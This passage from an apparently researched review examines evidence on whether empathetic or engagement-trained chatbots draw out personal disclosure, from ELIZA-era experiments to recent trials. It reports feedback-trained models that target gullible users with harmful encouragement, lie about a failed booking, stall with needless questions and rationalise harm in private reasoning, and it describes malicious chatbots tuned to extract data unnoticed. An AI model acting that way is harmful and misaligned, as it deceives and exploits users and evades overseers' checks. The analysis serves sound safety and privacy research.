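These figures complicate the argument that a chatbot draws out personal information to give better answers. The sadness was irrelevant to the facts, so it could not improve the answer, and the warm models became less accurate relative to the originals. If people tend to prefer a comforting reply to a correct one, a disclosure could raise the chatbot's ratings while making its answer worse. The study did not collect such ratings, so this is conjecture.

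The cause seems to be warmth rather than retraining itself. The version in *Nature* extends the comparison with cold training to a third model, GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Ibrahim and her co-authors suspected from the start that this would happen, because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others. A model that learns the tone may also learn to avoid contradicting people. The same reasoning applies to personal questions. Close friends ask about each other's marriages and medical results, so a model trained to sound like a close friend might start asking such questions even though its training examples don't include them.

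Training for warmth might also make models less likely to draw out disclosure. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, which left less room for questions. If shorter replies do contain fewer questions, training on single rewritten replies could produce a chatbot that says something kind without asking the user to say more.

The researchers already had the original and warm models answer the same 1,500 prompts to score warmth. An easy first check would be to count the personal questions and invitations in those replies. Testing whether a chatbot asks more as a conversation becomes intimate would require the models to talk to the same users over many turns, because single replies cannot show this.

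### Paying for approval

A company that trains a chatbot on feedback from its users, such as a thumbs-up, rewards something less directly tied to disclosure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot. The researchers trained the chatbot to favour what had earned high ratings and avoid what had earned low ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

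In one setting, users came to the chatbot as if to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The model almost always behaved well at first, but it began to encourage these users within a few rounds of training.

When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified the 2% from background information in the prompt, which described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers found that the exact cue did not matter, and the targeting persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

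The experiment shows that personal information can be very useful to a model trained on approval, because it reveals which users will reward which treatment. It cannot show whether the model learns to draw people out, because each conversation ended before the model could use an answer, and the model already had the description it needed. In a longer conversation without that description, the model would have to get the information from the user, for example by asking.

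Nobody has yet demonstrated that last step here. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than in conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

The researchers also point out that a model usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users do the rating, anything they reveal in the conversation helps the model tailor its reply to the person scoring it. Switching from hired raters to user feedback therefore makes personal information more useful for getting high ratings, whether or not people like being asked questions.

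Another of their settings did produce some needless questions. Users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and only the chatbot could see the error. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. At other times it acted as if it had never tried the tool, for example by asking for more information. This was one tactic among several, and travel details are hardly intimate. But the model had learned to put off a bad rating by asking questions whose answers couldn't help fix the booking. A companion chatbot could benefit in a similar way by asking about someone's childhood when it has nothing useful to say.

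Williams and Carroll's team tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this had little effect. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lying with subtler efforts to talk the user out of the trip. By analogy, filtering out blunt personal questions might produce a chatbot that gets the same answers by sounding concerned. Existing tests might not reveal the change, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

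Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. When the researchers let the therapy chatbot reason privately before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. If a chatbot trained this way asked a personal question, it would probably describe the question as caring in its private reasoning, whether or not the answer was useful.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. Williams and Carroll's team accept that most real people would not behave this way. They base their case on the 2% result, which suggests that a small minority is enough. Harmful behaviour also increased in another family of models, Google's Gemma 2, including a version with 27 billion parameters, which supports their case. The experiments are good evidence that models can learn through training to find and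 exploit such users if they exist, but they don't show how many there are.

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about increased sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the reversal as a sign that the trade-offs they studied already affect deployed systems. It is only indirect evidence here, because the concern was flattery rather than prying. It does suggest that a slight increase in a chatbot's inquisitiveness might escape notice, since users might simply find it polite, whereas they can easily recognise and complain about excessive flattery.

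### Paying for time

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used records of user interactions with the companion app Chai to train a reward model that predicts how engaging a reply will be. The chatbot produced several possible replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this raised average conversation length by up to 70% and the share of users who kept returning by more than 30%.

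The chatbot, a version of the now very old GPT-J model, did not need to learn anything from this reward. It only had to produce an engaging reply some of the time, and the filter selected those replies. A company could therefore make a product more inquisitive without training the chatbot to ask questions, and comparing the model before and after training would show no difference. Researchers who want to detect elicitation in such a product have to test the whole system, including the filter.

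Such a filter would plausibly favour questions, since a question gives people a reason to send another message. But conversation length is a poor measure of disclosure. Someone who stays 70% longer has more chances to mention a divorce, but could just as well spend the time making up a story.

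## Experiments on disclosure to computers before language models

Long before anyone trained chatbots on simulated users, psychologists and computer scientists tested how much real people would tell a machine, using on-screen forms, animated interviewers and scripted chatbots. Many current expectations about empathetic chatbots come from those experiments, although their results often conflict.

The history usually begins with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* explains that ELIZA, like other chatbots of that decade, followed simple rules of syntax and substitution. In its best-known script it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. This is only an anecdote,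 but it raises the question behind most of the later experiments, which is whether she confided in ELIZA because it seemed like a person or because it wasn't one.

### Confiding in a form

People confided in computers that could not hold a conversation. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared personal questions on a computer with similar questions on paper or in an interview. On average, people disclosed 0.33 standard deviations more on the computer, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The difference was larger when the comparison was with face-to-face interviews (0.62) than with paper (0.20). It was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for ordinary ones (0.16).

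These forms offered no sympathy, so a computer does not need to seem empathetic to get personal answers. But the effect was significantly smaller in the studies from 1992 to 1994 than in those up to 1982, when it was 0.63. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had become wiser about computers, yet the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew more about them, than among other adults. Some of the early disclosures may have been mistakes, because early programs often did not let people correct an answer.

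Weisband and Kiesler worried about misuse. They wrote that if people let down their guard in front of a screen, there was now "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people". They doubted that warnings would help much, because an earlier study had found that computer scientists disclosed even more to a computer than other people did.

### Two explanations

One explanation, which researchers call "Computers Are Social Actors", is that people confide in a computer because it seems social. On this view, people apply the habits of human conversation to any machine with a few human-like cues, so they respond to its disclosures with their own. The rival explanation is that people confide because the computer seems unable to judge them. Both could be true, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

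| What the experimenter changes | If people confide because the machine seems social | If people confide because it seems unable to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The computer discloses something first | They disclose more | Little changes |
| The computer looks or sounds more human | They disclose more | They disclose less, especially about stigmatised facts |
| People believe that a person is listening | They disclose as much or more | They disclose less |
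| The questions become more sensitive | The computer gains no particular advantage over a person | The computer's advantage grows |

If the social explanation is right, empathy training that makes a chatbot warmer should lead people to disclose more. If people mainly want to avoid judgement, warmth might have no effect, or might reduce disclosure by making the chatbot seem like somebody with opinions. People could disclose more to a chatbot that always validates them in either case, because it is friendly and never disapproves.

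The results from computer forms fit the judgement explanation, since the computer's advantage was largest when the questions were sensitive and when it was compared with a live interviewer. They are a poor test of the social explanation because a form has few social cues.

### Computers that disclose first

The marketing researcher Youngme Moon tested reciprocity directly in experiments published in 2000. People answered interview questions on a computer, which in some conditions displayed a statement about itself before each question. These statements began with trivial matters and gradually became more intimate. For example, the computer might display that users rarely needed its full processing speed before asking about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People in these conditions disclosed more intimate things, found the computer more attractive, and were more likely to buy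 a product from it.

Moon's computer did not claim to be human or to have feelings, so something that merely resembled an exchange of confidences was enough to draw out disclosure. *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) later found signs of reciprocity outside the laboratory, in a large set of social conversations between the public and a talking computer. Those conversations are weaker evidence that the computer's disclosures prompted the users', because talkative users may also have drawn more out of the system.

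*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes in detail a longer test that Lee and colleagues first published in 2020. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan chatted for seven to ten minutes a day with one of three versions of a scripted chatbot. Every version asked about the student's mood and day and, every other day, also asked two sensitive questions on subjects such as abuse, money and sexual relationships. Two versions also made small talk, in which the guarded one gave mostly general opinions and the open one described deep feelings and past experiences that Lee had based on the life of a human counsellor.

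Raters scored the feelings in each answer from 1, for none, to 3, for deep feelings such as humiliation or fear. In the third week, answers to the sensitive questions averaged 2.3 with the open chatbot, 2.2 with the guarded one and 1.56 with the version that made no small talk. The open and guarded chatbots did not differ significantly. For these questions, the small talk may have mattered more than the chatbot's disclosures about itself.

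Other comparisons favour reciprocity more clearly. Over the three weeks, students with the open chatbot wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions than those with the guarded one. They also expressed more feeling in their daily journal entries in the third and fourth weeks. The groups barely differed in how much factual information they revealed. The open chatbot seems to have drawn out students' feelings about events more than the events themselves, and the groups took over a week to diverge.

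Students who used the open chatbot reported feeling closer to it by the third week, though their trust did not rise significantly. One explained that because the chatbot had shared its own experience, it was "my responsibility to answer its questions seriously". The social explanation predicts this sense of obligation, which is a less comfortable reason for confiding than feeling safe.

People do not always reciprocate a chatbot's disclosures. In *User self-disclosure towards a sexual health chatbot*, a student thesis with 120 participants, neither the chatbot's own disclosures nor its human-like cues had a clear effect on what people revealed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the wider findings as mixed and cites a case in which a chatbot's deep disclosures did not create intimacy.

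### Who people think is listening

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested the fear of judgement by changing what people believed about an interviewer. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk to an animated woman. The character asked where they came from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally about cheerful subjects such as what they were proud of. It nodded, smiled and offered sympathy as they talked.

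The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and told the others that a colleague in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Separately, the researchers varied whether a person actually chose the character's replies.

People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged than those who believed a person was controlling it, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. They also made less effort to present themselves favourably, scoring 56.3 against 59.8. The paper reports the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 it reports for self-presentation.

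Whether a person was actually in control did not affect either measure. Some participants therefore felt safer because they believed no one was listening, even though a hidden operator was. This may be the experiment's most important result for privacy, because it shows that a feeling of safety can depend entirely on a false belief.

The analysis covered only 154 of the 239 recruits, mostly because many gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the character. Excluding people after random assignment can leave groups that differ in more than their belief about who was in control. The questionnaires also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. A journal version of the study, also from 2014, partly addressed this. Observers rated the people who believed a computer controlled the character as more willing to disclose, and those people showed sadness more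 intensely.

The human supposedly controlling the system was an unusually unappealing listener. Participants were told that a stranger would watch them on a screen and reply from a stock of recorded lines, which gave them an observer but little company. One participant complained about the people in the other room: "[I] would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there". The experiment is good evidence that people dislike an audience, but weaker evidence that they prefer a machine to an attentive person.

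*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* reports the opposite result. Each participant had short, open-ended conversations with two chatbots, one of which the researchers falsely introduced as human. People disclosed more to the supposed human and found it more comforting. They also rated that conversation as more emotionally supportive, according to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. The results may differ because the supposed human was a conversation partner here but a hidden observer in the earlier experiment. The subject probably matters too, since people have less to fear from an open-ended chat than from an interview about their symptoms.

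*Digital confessions* reports an experiment in which 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot, each in a more or a less empathetic version. People feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, and they reported disclosing equally intimate things to both. Only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate the disclosures were. The more empathetic style had no direct effect.

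Human-like features sometimes reduced disclosure of the most sensitive matters. In a counselling experiment that *From robots to chatbots* reviews, users disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, particularly if it also had an introverted personality. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients gave a virtual human increasingly flattering answers over time, while patients using a text system gave less flattering ones. People may have wanted to impress the character as they got to know it. A picture alone may not have this effect. In an unpublished study that Weisband and Kiesler describe, a small image of an interviewer did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer did.

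### The average result

The broadest comparison, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference in how much people disclosed to artificial and human partners. A Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, strongly favoured no difference. The review gathered 162 studies that compared an artificial partner with a human one performing the same role equally well. Its meta-analysis used 146 of these, published between 2003 and 2024, though only some measured self-disclosure.

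This result is hard to explain by either influence alone. Across the wider set of studies, people found artificial partners less likeable and less socially present, so a purely social account would predict less disclosure to them. If freedom from judgement were the main influence, people should have disclosed more to them. The two influences might cancel out, but then people should disclose more to the machine in studies of embarrassing subjects and more to the human in studies of friendly chats. Zhou and colleagues found no significant variation between the disclosure studies. Both influences may be weak, or there may have been too few studies to detect the variation.

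The 1996 figure of 0.62 does not necessarily contradict this. Weisband and Kiesler compared a silent form with an interviewer in the room, whereas Zhou's team had both partners do the same job. Much of the form's advantage may have come from removing the interviewer, and a chatbot that seems like an interviewer partly undoes that.

Researchers have fewer studies to pool on health, where disclosure matters most. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) narrowed 2,197 citations to 21 quantitative studies.

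### Symptoms and relief

Clinicians have good reason to want a machine that people confide in, because patients often hide the facts that matter most to their treatment, such as drug use or suicidal thoughts. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1973 computer interview that asked patients about suicide. The patients answered more honestly than they did with traditional methods, and they preferred the computer interview.

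*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested a virtual interviewer with American service members who had just returned from Afghanistan. The military's official health form goes on a soldier's record, which discourages people from admitting to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The service members reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either the official form or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger group showed a similar pattern that fell just short of statistical significance.

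Because the anonymous form had already removed the threat to the soldier's career, anonymity alone cannot easily explain why soldiers disclosed more to the interviewer. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport. If they are right, a friendly manner makes disclosure easier once anonymity has made it safe. But the interviewer also asked its questions aloud in a conversation, which might have jogged soldiers' memories without any rapport. A higher count is also not necessarily more accurate, although soldiers are more likely to under-report than to over-report.

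Ho, Hancock and Miner asked in 2018 whether people feel better after confiding in a machine. They randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings or facts, as Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* explains. Participants believed they were talking to either a chatbot or a person, but a person wrote all the replies. This kept the quality of the conversation similar and isolated the effect of the belief.

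*Replika in the Metaverse* reports that its 98 participants gained as much emotionally, psychologically and in their sense of the relationship from a supposed chatbot as from a person, and that talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. This favours the social explanation, at least for what happens after the disclosure. But 98 people in four groups is a small sample for showing that two things are equal. Among those who talked about their feelings, the experiment could reliably have detected only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It also does not show whether a chatbot of 2018 could have written replies as good as a person's.

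### When a doctor reads the answers

In the fourth week of Lee's study, the chatbot introduced the students to a psychiatrist called Dr Yamamoto, showed them their earlier answers to the sensitive questions, and asked whether they would share those answers with him. They could edit or withhold anything. If the students had confided in the chatbot only because no human would judge them, many should have refused to share their answers.

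Students in all three groups shared between 91% and 93% of their answers. Before sharing, students whose chatbot made no small talk cut material from 19% of their answers, compared with 8% for the guarded chatbot and 6% for the open one. Lee sees this as a sign that trust in a chatbot can pass to a human professional. But the open chatbot also praised Dr Yamamoto in its small talk, which Lee intended to build trust in him, so what the chatbot disclosed about itself may not explain the difference.

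When students did cut something, they usually cut the feelings. One had told the chatbot that an ex-boyfriend had sexually abused her and that she felt frightened and desperate, but she sent the doctor only the fact of the abuse. A professional who relied on the shared version would not have learned how the abuse had affected her.

Six students who used the open chatbot were surprised by the request. One was at first offended, having "disclosed a lot of secrets" believing the conversation was private. Yet Lee had told every student at the start that the research team would see the conversations. Like the disabled users whom Taheri and Carrington's team interviewed, these students had two audiences, and being told once about the second was apparently not enough for them to keep it in mind for three weeks.

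Lee asked students for permission before the doctor saw what they had said, and let them revise it. This is much better than most cases in which a disclosure reaches someone by accident, and it shows that a disclosure can be useful to a professional without being passed on automatically.

### What a fixed script leaves out

Lee and the designers of the virtual interviewer wrote their questions in advance, so their experiments could measure how people answered a question, but not what happens when a system learns which questions get each person to disclose. If a student skipped a question about abuse, Lee's chatbot moved on. A model rewarded for drawing out disclosure could return to the subject a week later, in gentler words, after the student had mentioned a bad relationship.

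Experiments with scripted chatbots may underestimate how much people would disclose to an adaptive one. Lee's students put less feeling into their journals as the weeks passed, and some grew bored with similar questions every day. Others were disappointed that the chatbot confided in them but never responded to what they said. A chatbot that remembered their answers and replied to the details would remove both complaints.

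They may also overstate it. One student remarked that the chatbot "was not intelligent enough to make a judgment", and people may feel safe with a script because it clearly doesn't understand them. A chatbot that understands what they say and brings it up again a month later could lose that advantage. Testing this requires experiments with language models, and even some of those use fixed replies. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) labelled a language model as human and attributed the closeness people felt to it to how much it disclosed. However, the researchers had generated its replies in advance, so it could not adjust them to each participant.

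## Randomised trials with language-model chatbots

Unlike scripted chatbots, language models can follow up on what someone has just told them. Researchers have run several randomised trials with them, some lasting one conversation and others a month. The trials mostly test whether a chatbot's manner changes how much people disclose, or how they feel about disclosing. None of the researchers trained a chatbot on its users' ratings or moods, so these trials cannot show what an empathy reward does to a model.

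### Chatbots built to pry

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied what happens when a chatbot is deliberately built to collect personal data. They created 12 chatbots by writing four sets of instructions and giving each to three open models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from Mistral.

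The researchers recruited people online, told them only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and randomly assigned each person to one of the 12 chatbots. People could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire, which left 502 participants, 40 to 45 per chatbot. Participants learned the study's real purpose at the end and could withdraw their data.

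| Chatbot | What its instructions told it to do | Personal data it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat with the user | Least, usually close to none |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal information at every turn | Most |
| User-benefit | Help with the user's request, then ask for personal information | About as much as the direct chatbot |
| Reciprocal | Help and ask, but also sympathise, validate feelings, share short stories about other people and promise confidentiality | Less than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, more than the benign one |

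Zhan's team counted the disclosures with another language model, which picked out personal details in 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. One researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results largely matched the model's (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

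The reciprocal chatbot came third out of four by the count of personal details, and the gap between it and the two leaders was highly significant. Zhan and colleagues still call reciprocity the clear winner in their discussion, and their abstract describes strategies based on "the social nature of privacy" as the most effective, which could mislead readers about the ranking. They prefer the reciprocal chatbot because it aroused so little suspicion.

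People who talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots felt that they asked for too much personal information, found their questions less relevant and less justified, and saw more risk to their privacy. Participants showed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit one. The reciprocal chatbot asked for far more information than the benign one but scored about as well on trust and the relevance of its questions.

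Many people protected themselves by lying. One told the direct chatbot, "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". The recruitment service held some of the participants' real details, such as age and country, so the researchers could check a sample of those who admitted to giving false information. They confirmed 40 cases, 16 of them with the direct chatbot, 17 with the user-benefit one, four with the reciprocal one and three with the benign one.

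The reciprocal chatbot therefore obtained less information, but a larger share of it was probably true. Zhan and colleagues did not count the true details separately, so the trial does not show which chatbot obtained the most of them. Calling one chatbot the "most effective" means judging how much information an attacker should give up for accuracy and a lower chance of detection.

The count may also undervalue what people told the reciprocal chatbot. Stating a name, age, gender, city and job reveals five details. One participant asked the chatbot for honeymoon advice and, after a few questions, explained that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the match. This might add no more to the count than those five facts, though most people would consider it more intimate.

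### A form that people could skip

Zhan's team also tested how much people would reveal without a chatbot, by showing 50 new participants a web form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 12 (24%) provided any, and the three who completed every field all gave false information. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot, as did 40 of 43 (93%) to the reciprocal one.

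This seems to contradict Weisband and Kiesler's review, in which people revealed more to computer forms than to interviewers. But participants in those older studies were answering the researchers' questions, whereas Zhan's form began by letting people choose between providing data and continuing without it. A chatbot asks its questions during a conversation, with no button for declining them. People answered 84% of the personal questions from the user-benefit chatbot and 88% of those from the reciprocal one.

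The comparison with the form still overstates the chatbots' effect on disclosure. The researchers recruited the form group separately, so they did not randomly assign participants to the form or a chatbot. They also compared the form only with the two chatbots that had elicited the most disclosure. The benign chatbot is a fairer baseline because participants were as likely to be assigned to it as to any other chatbot.

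### What the trial leaves untested

The researchers instructed the reciprocal chatbot to ask for personal data as well as to be kind. In the conversations, the three data-seeking chatbots asked about equally often, while the benign one rarely asked. The reciprocal chatbot may therefore have outperformed the benign one purely by asking. The researchers did not build a chatbot that sympathised but never asked, which they would have needed to measure the effect of empathy by itself.

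The user-benefit chatbot is a better comparison for isolating the effect of empathy, because the reciprocal chatbot was instructed to follow the same two steps, helping and asking, and also to express sympathy. People disclosed less to the reciprocal chatbot. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that an empathetic manner makes people reveal more.

But the added instructions changed more than the tone. When one person wanted career advice, the user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age, and they had to repeat the question to get back to the subject. The reciprocal chatbot usually asked about what the user had brought up, so it may have collected fewer basic facts simply because it asked for them less often. Its promise of confidentiality could also have made people feel safe even without its sympathy.

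A few participants disliked the chatbot's sympathy and found its stories about other people inauthentic. One of them asked, "Why are you asking me this information? You don't need it." No participants complained about the supportive tone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a better chatbot would drop the stories for people who found them artificial.

The large Llama model obtained more personal information than either of the small models. It often asked several questions at once, and people noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not see it as a greater risk to their privacy. The Mistral model obtained the least. It usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then drifted into just answering questions. All three models are far less capable than those people use in 2026, which would presumably follow such instructions more reliably.

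### Going after a particular fact

A chatbot that elicits financial or medical details is more worrying than one that elicits ages and hobbies. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2025) tested chatbots that adapted their communication style to obtain a chosen type of information while helping with an ordinary task. Across all the styles, these chatbots obtained at least one item of the chosen type in 61.7% of conversations, and a comparison chatbot did so in 20.2%.

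The comparison chatbot also tried to obtain personal information, so the difference reflects how the chatbots communicated, not whether they sought data. The size of the difference is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give the comparison figure as 32.7% elsewhere in the paper, which would make the advantage much smaller. The trial also had only 84 participants, most of them young Chinese people with technical backgrounds, spread over 14 conditions. Each condition had about six people, though each person held nine conversations. The researchers counted the details people gave but did not check whether they were true.

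Participants often described these chatbots as friendly, polite or empathetic. One said it was hard to refuse "due to its enthusiastic appearance". A student in Lee's experiment similarly felt responsible for answering a chatbot seriously. Others assumed that the chatbot needed the information to help them.

These reactions make it harder to interpret any survey in which people who see a chatbot as empathetic also report telling it more. The chatbot may seem empathetic partly because it asks relevant personal questions. If so, the correlation would not show that people saw it as empathetic before they disclosed more.

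### The same questions from a companion or a stranger

Researchers have to keep a chatbot's questions fixed to separate the effects of its manner from those of its questions. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) did this in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, while varying how the chatbot described its relationship with the user. One version introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember the user and get to know them, and the other as a "friendly stranger" that would forget everything. The companion version also displayed the first day's conversation above the second day's.

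In the trial, 127 Americans each had two conversations about a day apart, each typically lasting around three minutes. One conversation consisted of four questions about loneliness and relationships, and the other of four about hobbies and tastes. The researchers randomised which conversation came first. They wrote the questions in advance, and OpenAI's GPT-4o acknowledged the answers.

The table gives average scores for the stranger first and the companion second. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and bold marks a statistically significant difference.

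| Topic order | Conversation | Comfort disclosing | Enjoyment | Wish to continue | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness first | Day 1: loneliness | **5.92 / 5.20** | 5.09 / 4.88 | 4.73 / 4.66 | 83 / 66 |
| Loneliness first | Day 2: hobbies | 6.11 / 5.69 | 5.18 / 5.00 | 4.97 / 4.61 | 80 / 73 |
| Hobbies first | Day 1: hobbies | 5.66 / 5.88 | 4.90 / 5.55 | **4.43 / 5.48** | 82 / 67 |
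| Hobbies first | Day 2: loneliness | 6.04 / 5.87 | **4.77 / 5.70** | **4.27 / 5.24** | 90 / 80 |

When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people felt more comfortable answering a stranger than the companion, and some of those with the companion found it intrusive. When hobbies came first, the difference in comfort had gone by the time the chatbot asked about loneliness, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. One participant said that starting with books and music made it easier to open up the next day.

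None of this had a detectable effect on disclosure. People rated themselves as equally honest with both versions, and the length of their answers did not differ significantly, averaging 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion. Honesty ratings were above 6.4 out of 7 in both groups, so they had little room to rise. The researchers counted words but chose not to read the answers. This protected the participants, but it meant the trial did not measure how intimate the answers were.

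The significant results come from comparisons between groups of about 30 people, so they need repeating. Among people talking to the companion, those who began with hobbies had a stronger wish to continue on both days (5.48 and 5.24) than those who began with loneliness (4.66 and 4.61), though Cox and colleagues did not test that difference. If the difference is real, a chatbot rewarded for repeat visits could learn to ask about hobbies first and leave loneliness until the next day. People usually make friends in that order too, so the order alone would be poor evidence of a problem.

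The stranger's promise to forget was only partly true, because the researchers stored what people wrote to both versions for debugging and word counts. As in Gratch and Lucas's experiment with a hidden operator, some people's comfort depended on a slightly mistaken belief about their audience.

### Varying empathy alone

Cox's team varied the relationship the chatbot claimed to have with the user, not its empathy, but empathy could be varied in the same way. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a robot: a control, one that gave small signals of attention while people talked, and one that combined those signals with active listening. All three asked the same nine questions, which began as ice-breakers and ended with deeply personal matters, so a difference in disclosure between the groups would come from how the robot listened.

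The same design is harder to apply to the wording of a chatbot's replies, because people don't always notice when researchers vary how empathetic the wording is. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a long-term trial of chatbots that coach people to exercise, included a version designed to show little empathy. A language model rated that version's replies as significantly less empathetic on all three dimensions it scored, but some participants rated that version the most empathetic.

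More empathetic replies still seemed to help the participants, but the reported benefits concern outcomes such as whether people intended to follow the advice and how useful they found it, not disclosure. The mismatch between the empathy in the replies and the empathy that people perceived matters for any trial of disclosure. If empathy made no difference to what people revealed, the reason might be that empathy has no effect, or that the participants could not tell the versions apart. Researchers would therefore have to measure both actual and perceived empathy.

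Direct evidence on empathy alone is scarce. In October 2026 Cao and colleagues described the research linking AI empathy to privacy risks as "relevant, though indirect", because it mostly concerns chatbots that express emotions or seem human. The experiment in *Digital confessions* did vary empathy and found no direct effect.

A trial that varied warmth and questioning separately would fill the gap, but it would have to be large. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each. Zhan's team had about 125 people per strategy, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 standard deviations or more.

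### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Longer trials come closer to how people use chatbots, and they give trust time to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text version, a voice version with a neutral, professional manner, or a more expressive and responsive voice version. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

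The researchers measured disclosure in an exploratory analysis, using a language model to score how much information, thoughts and feelings the user revealed in each conversation. People disclosed more in text than with either voice. They disclosed more overall with the engaging voice than with the neutral voice, including more information and more thoughts, but revealed similar levels of feeling with both.

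Comparing the two voices is more useful here because both groups spoke aloud. By an automated count, 43% of the engaging voice's messages were empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. The more empathetic chatbot drew out more disclosure, but not of feelings, where empathy might seem most likely to matter. In Lee's experiment, by contrast, the more open chatbot drew out feelings rather than facts.

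Fang's team did not hold the questions constant, so people may have disclosed more to the engaging voice just because it asked more. People also made more small talk with the engaging voice and went to the neutral one more often for advice and explanations.

Text conversations had the highest share of empathetic messages, at 47%, and the most disclosure. The empathy may not have caused the disclosure, however. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may disclose more when typing because nobody can overhear them. The text conversations also contained many personal questions.

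People disclosed the most to the text version, although they spent the least time with it, an average of 4.4 minutes a day compared with 6.2 for the engaging voice. The published scores are averages over the whole month, so they do not show whether people disclosed more as the weeks went on.

### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, enrolled 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and followed them week by week. Participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

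To control how relationship-seeking the model's replies were, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to create five versions of the model. Unlike written instructions, the vector kept working when simulated users told the model to change its manner.

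Relationship-seeking is broader than empathy because it includes the model's disclosures about itself. The researchers also randomised whether the model remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed emotional and personal subjects or debated British policy.

Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with this AI" on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 68, well above the scores for the study's other measures of attachment. The relationship-seeking versions raised the average by 2.5 points compared with the relationship-avoiding ones, a small and barely statistically significant effect.

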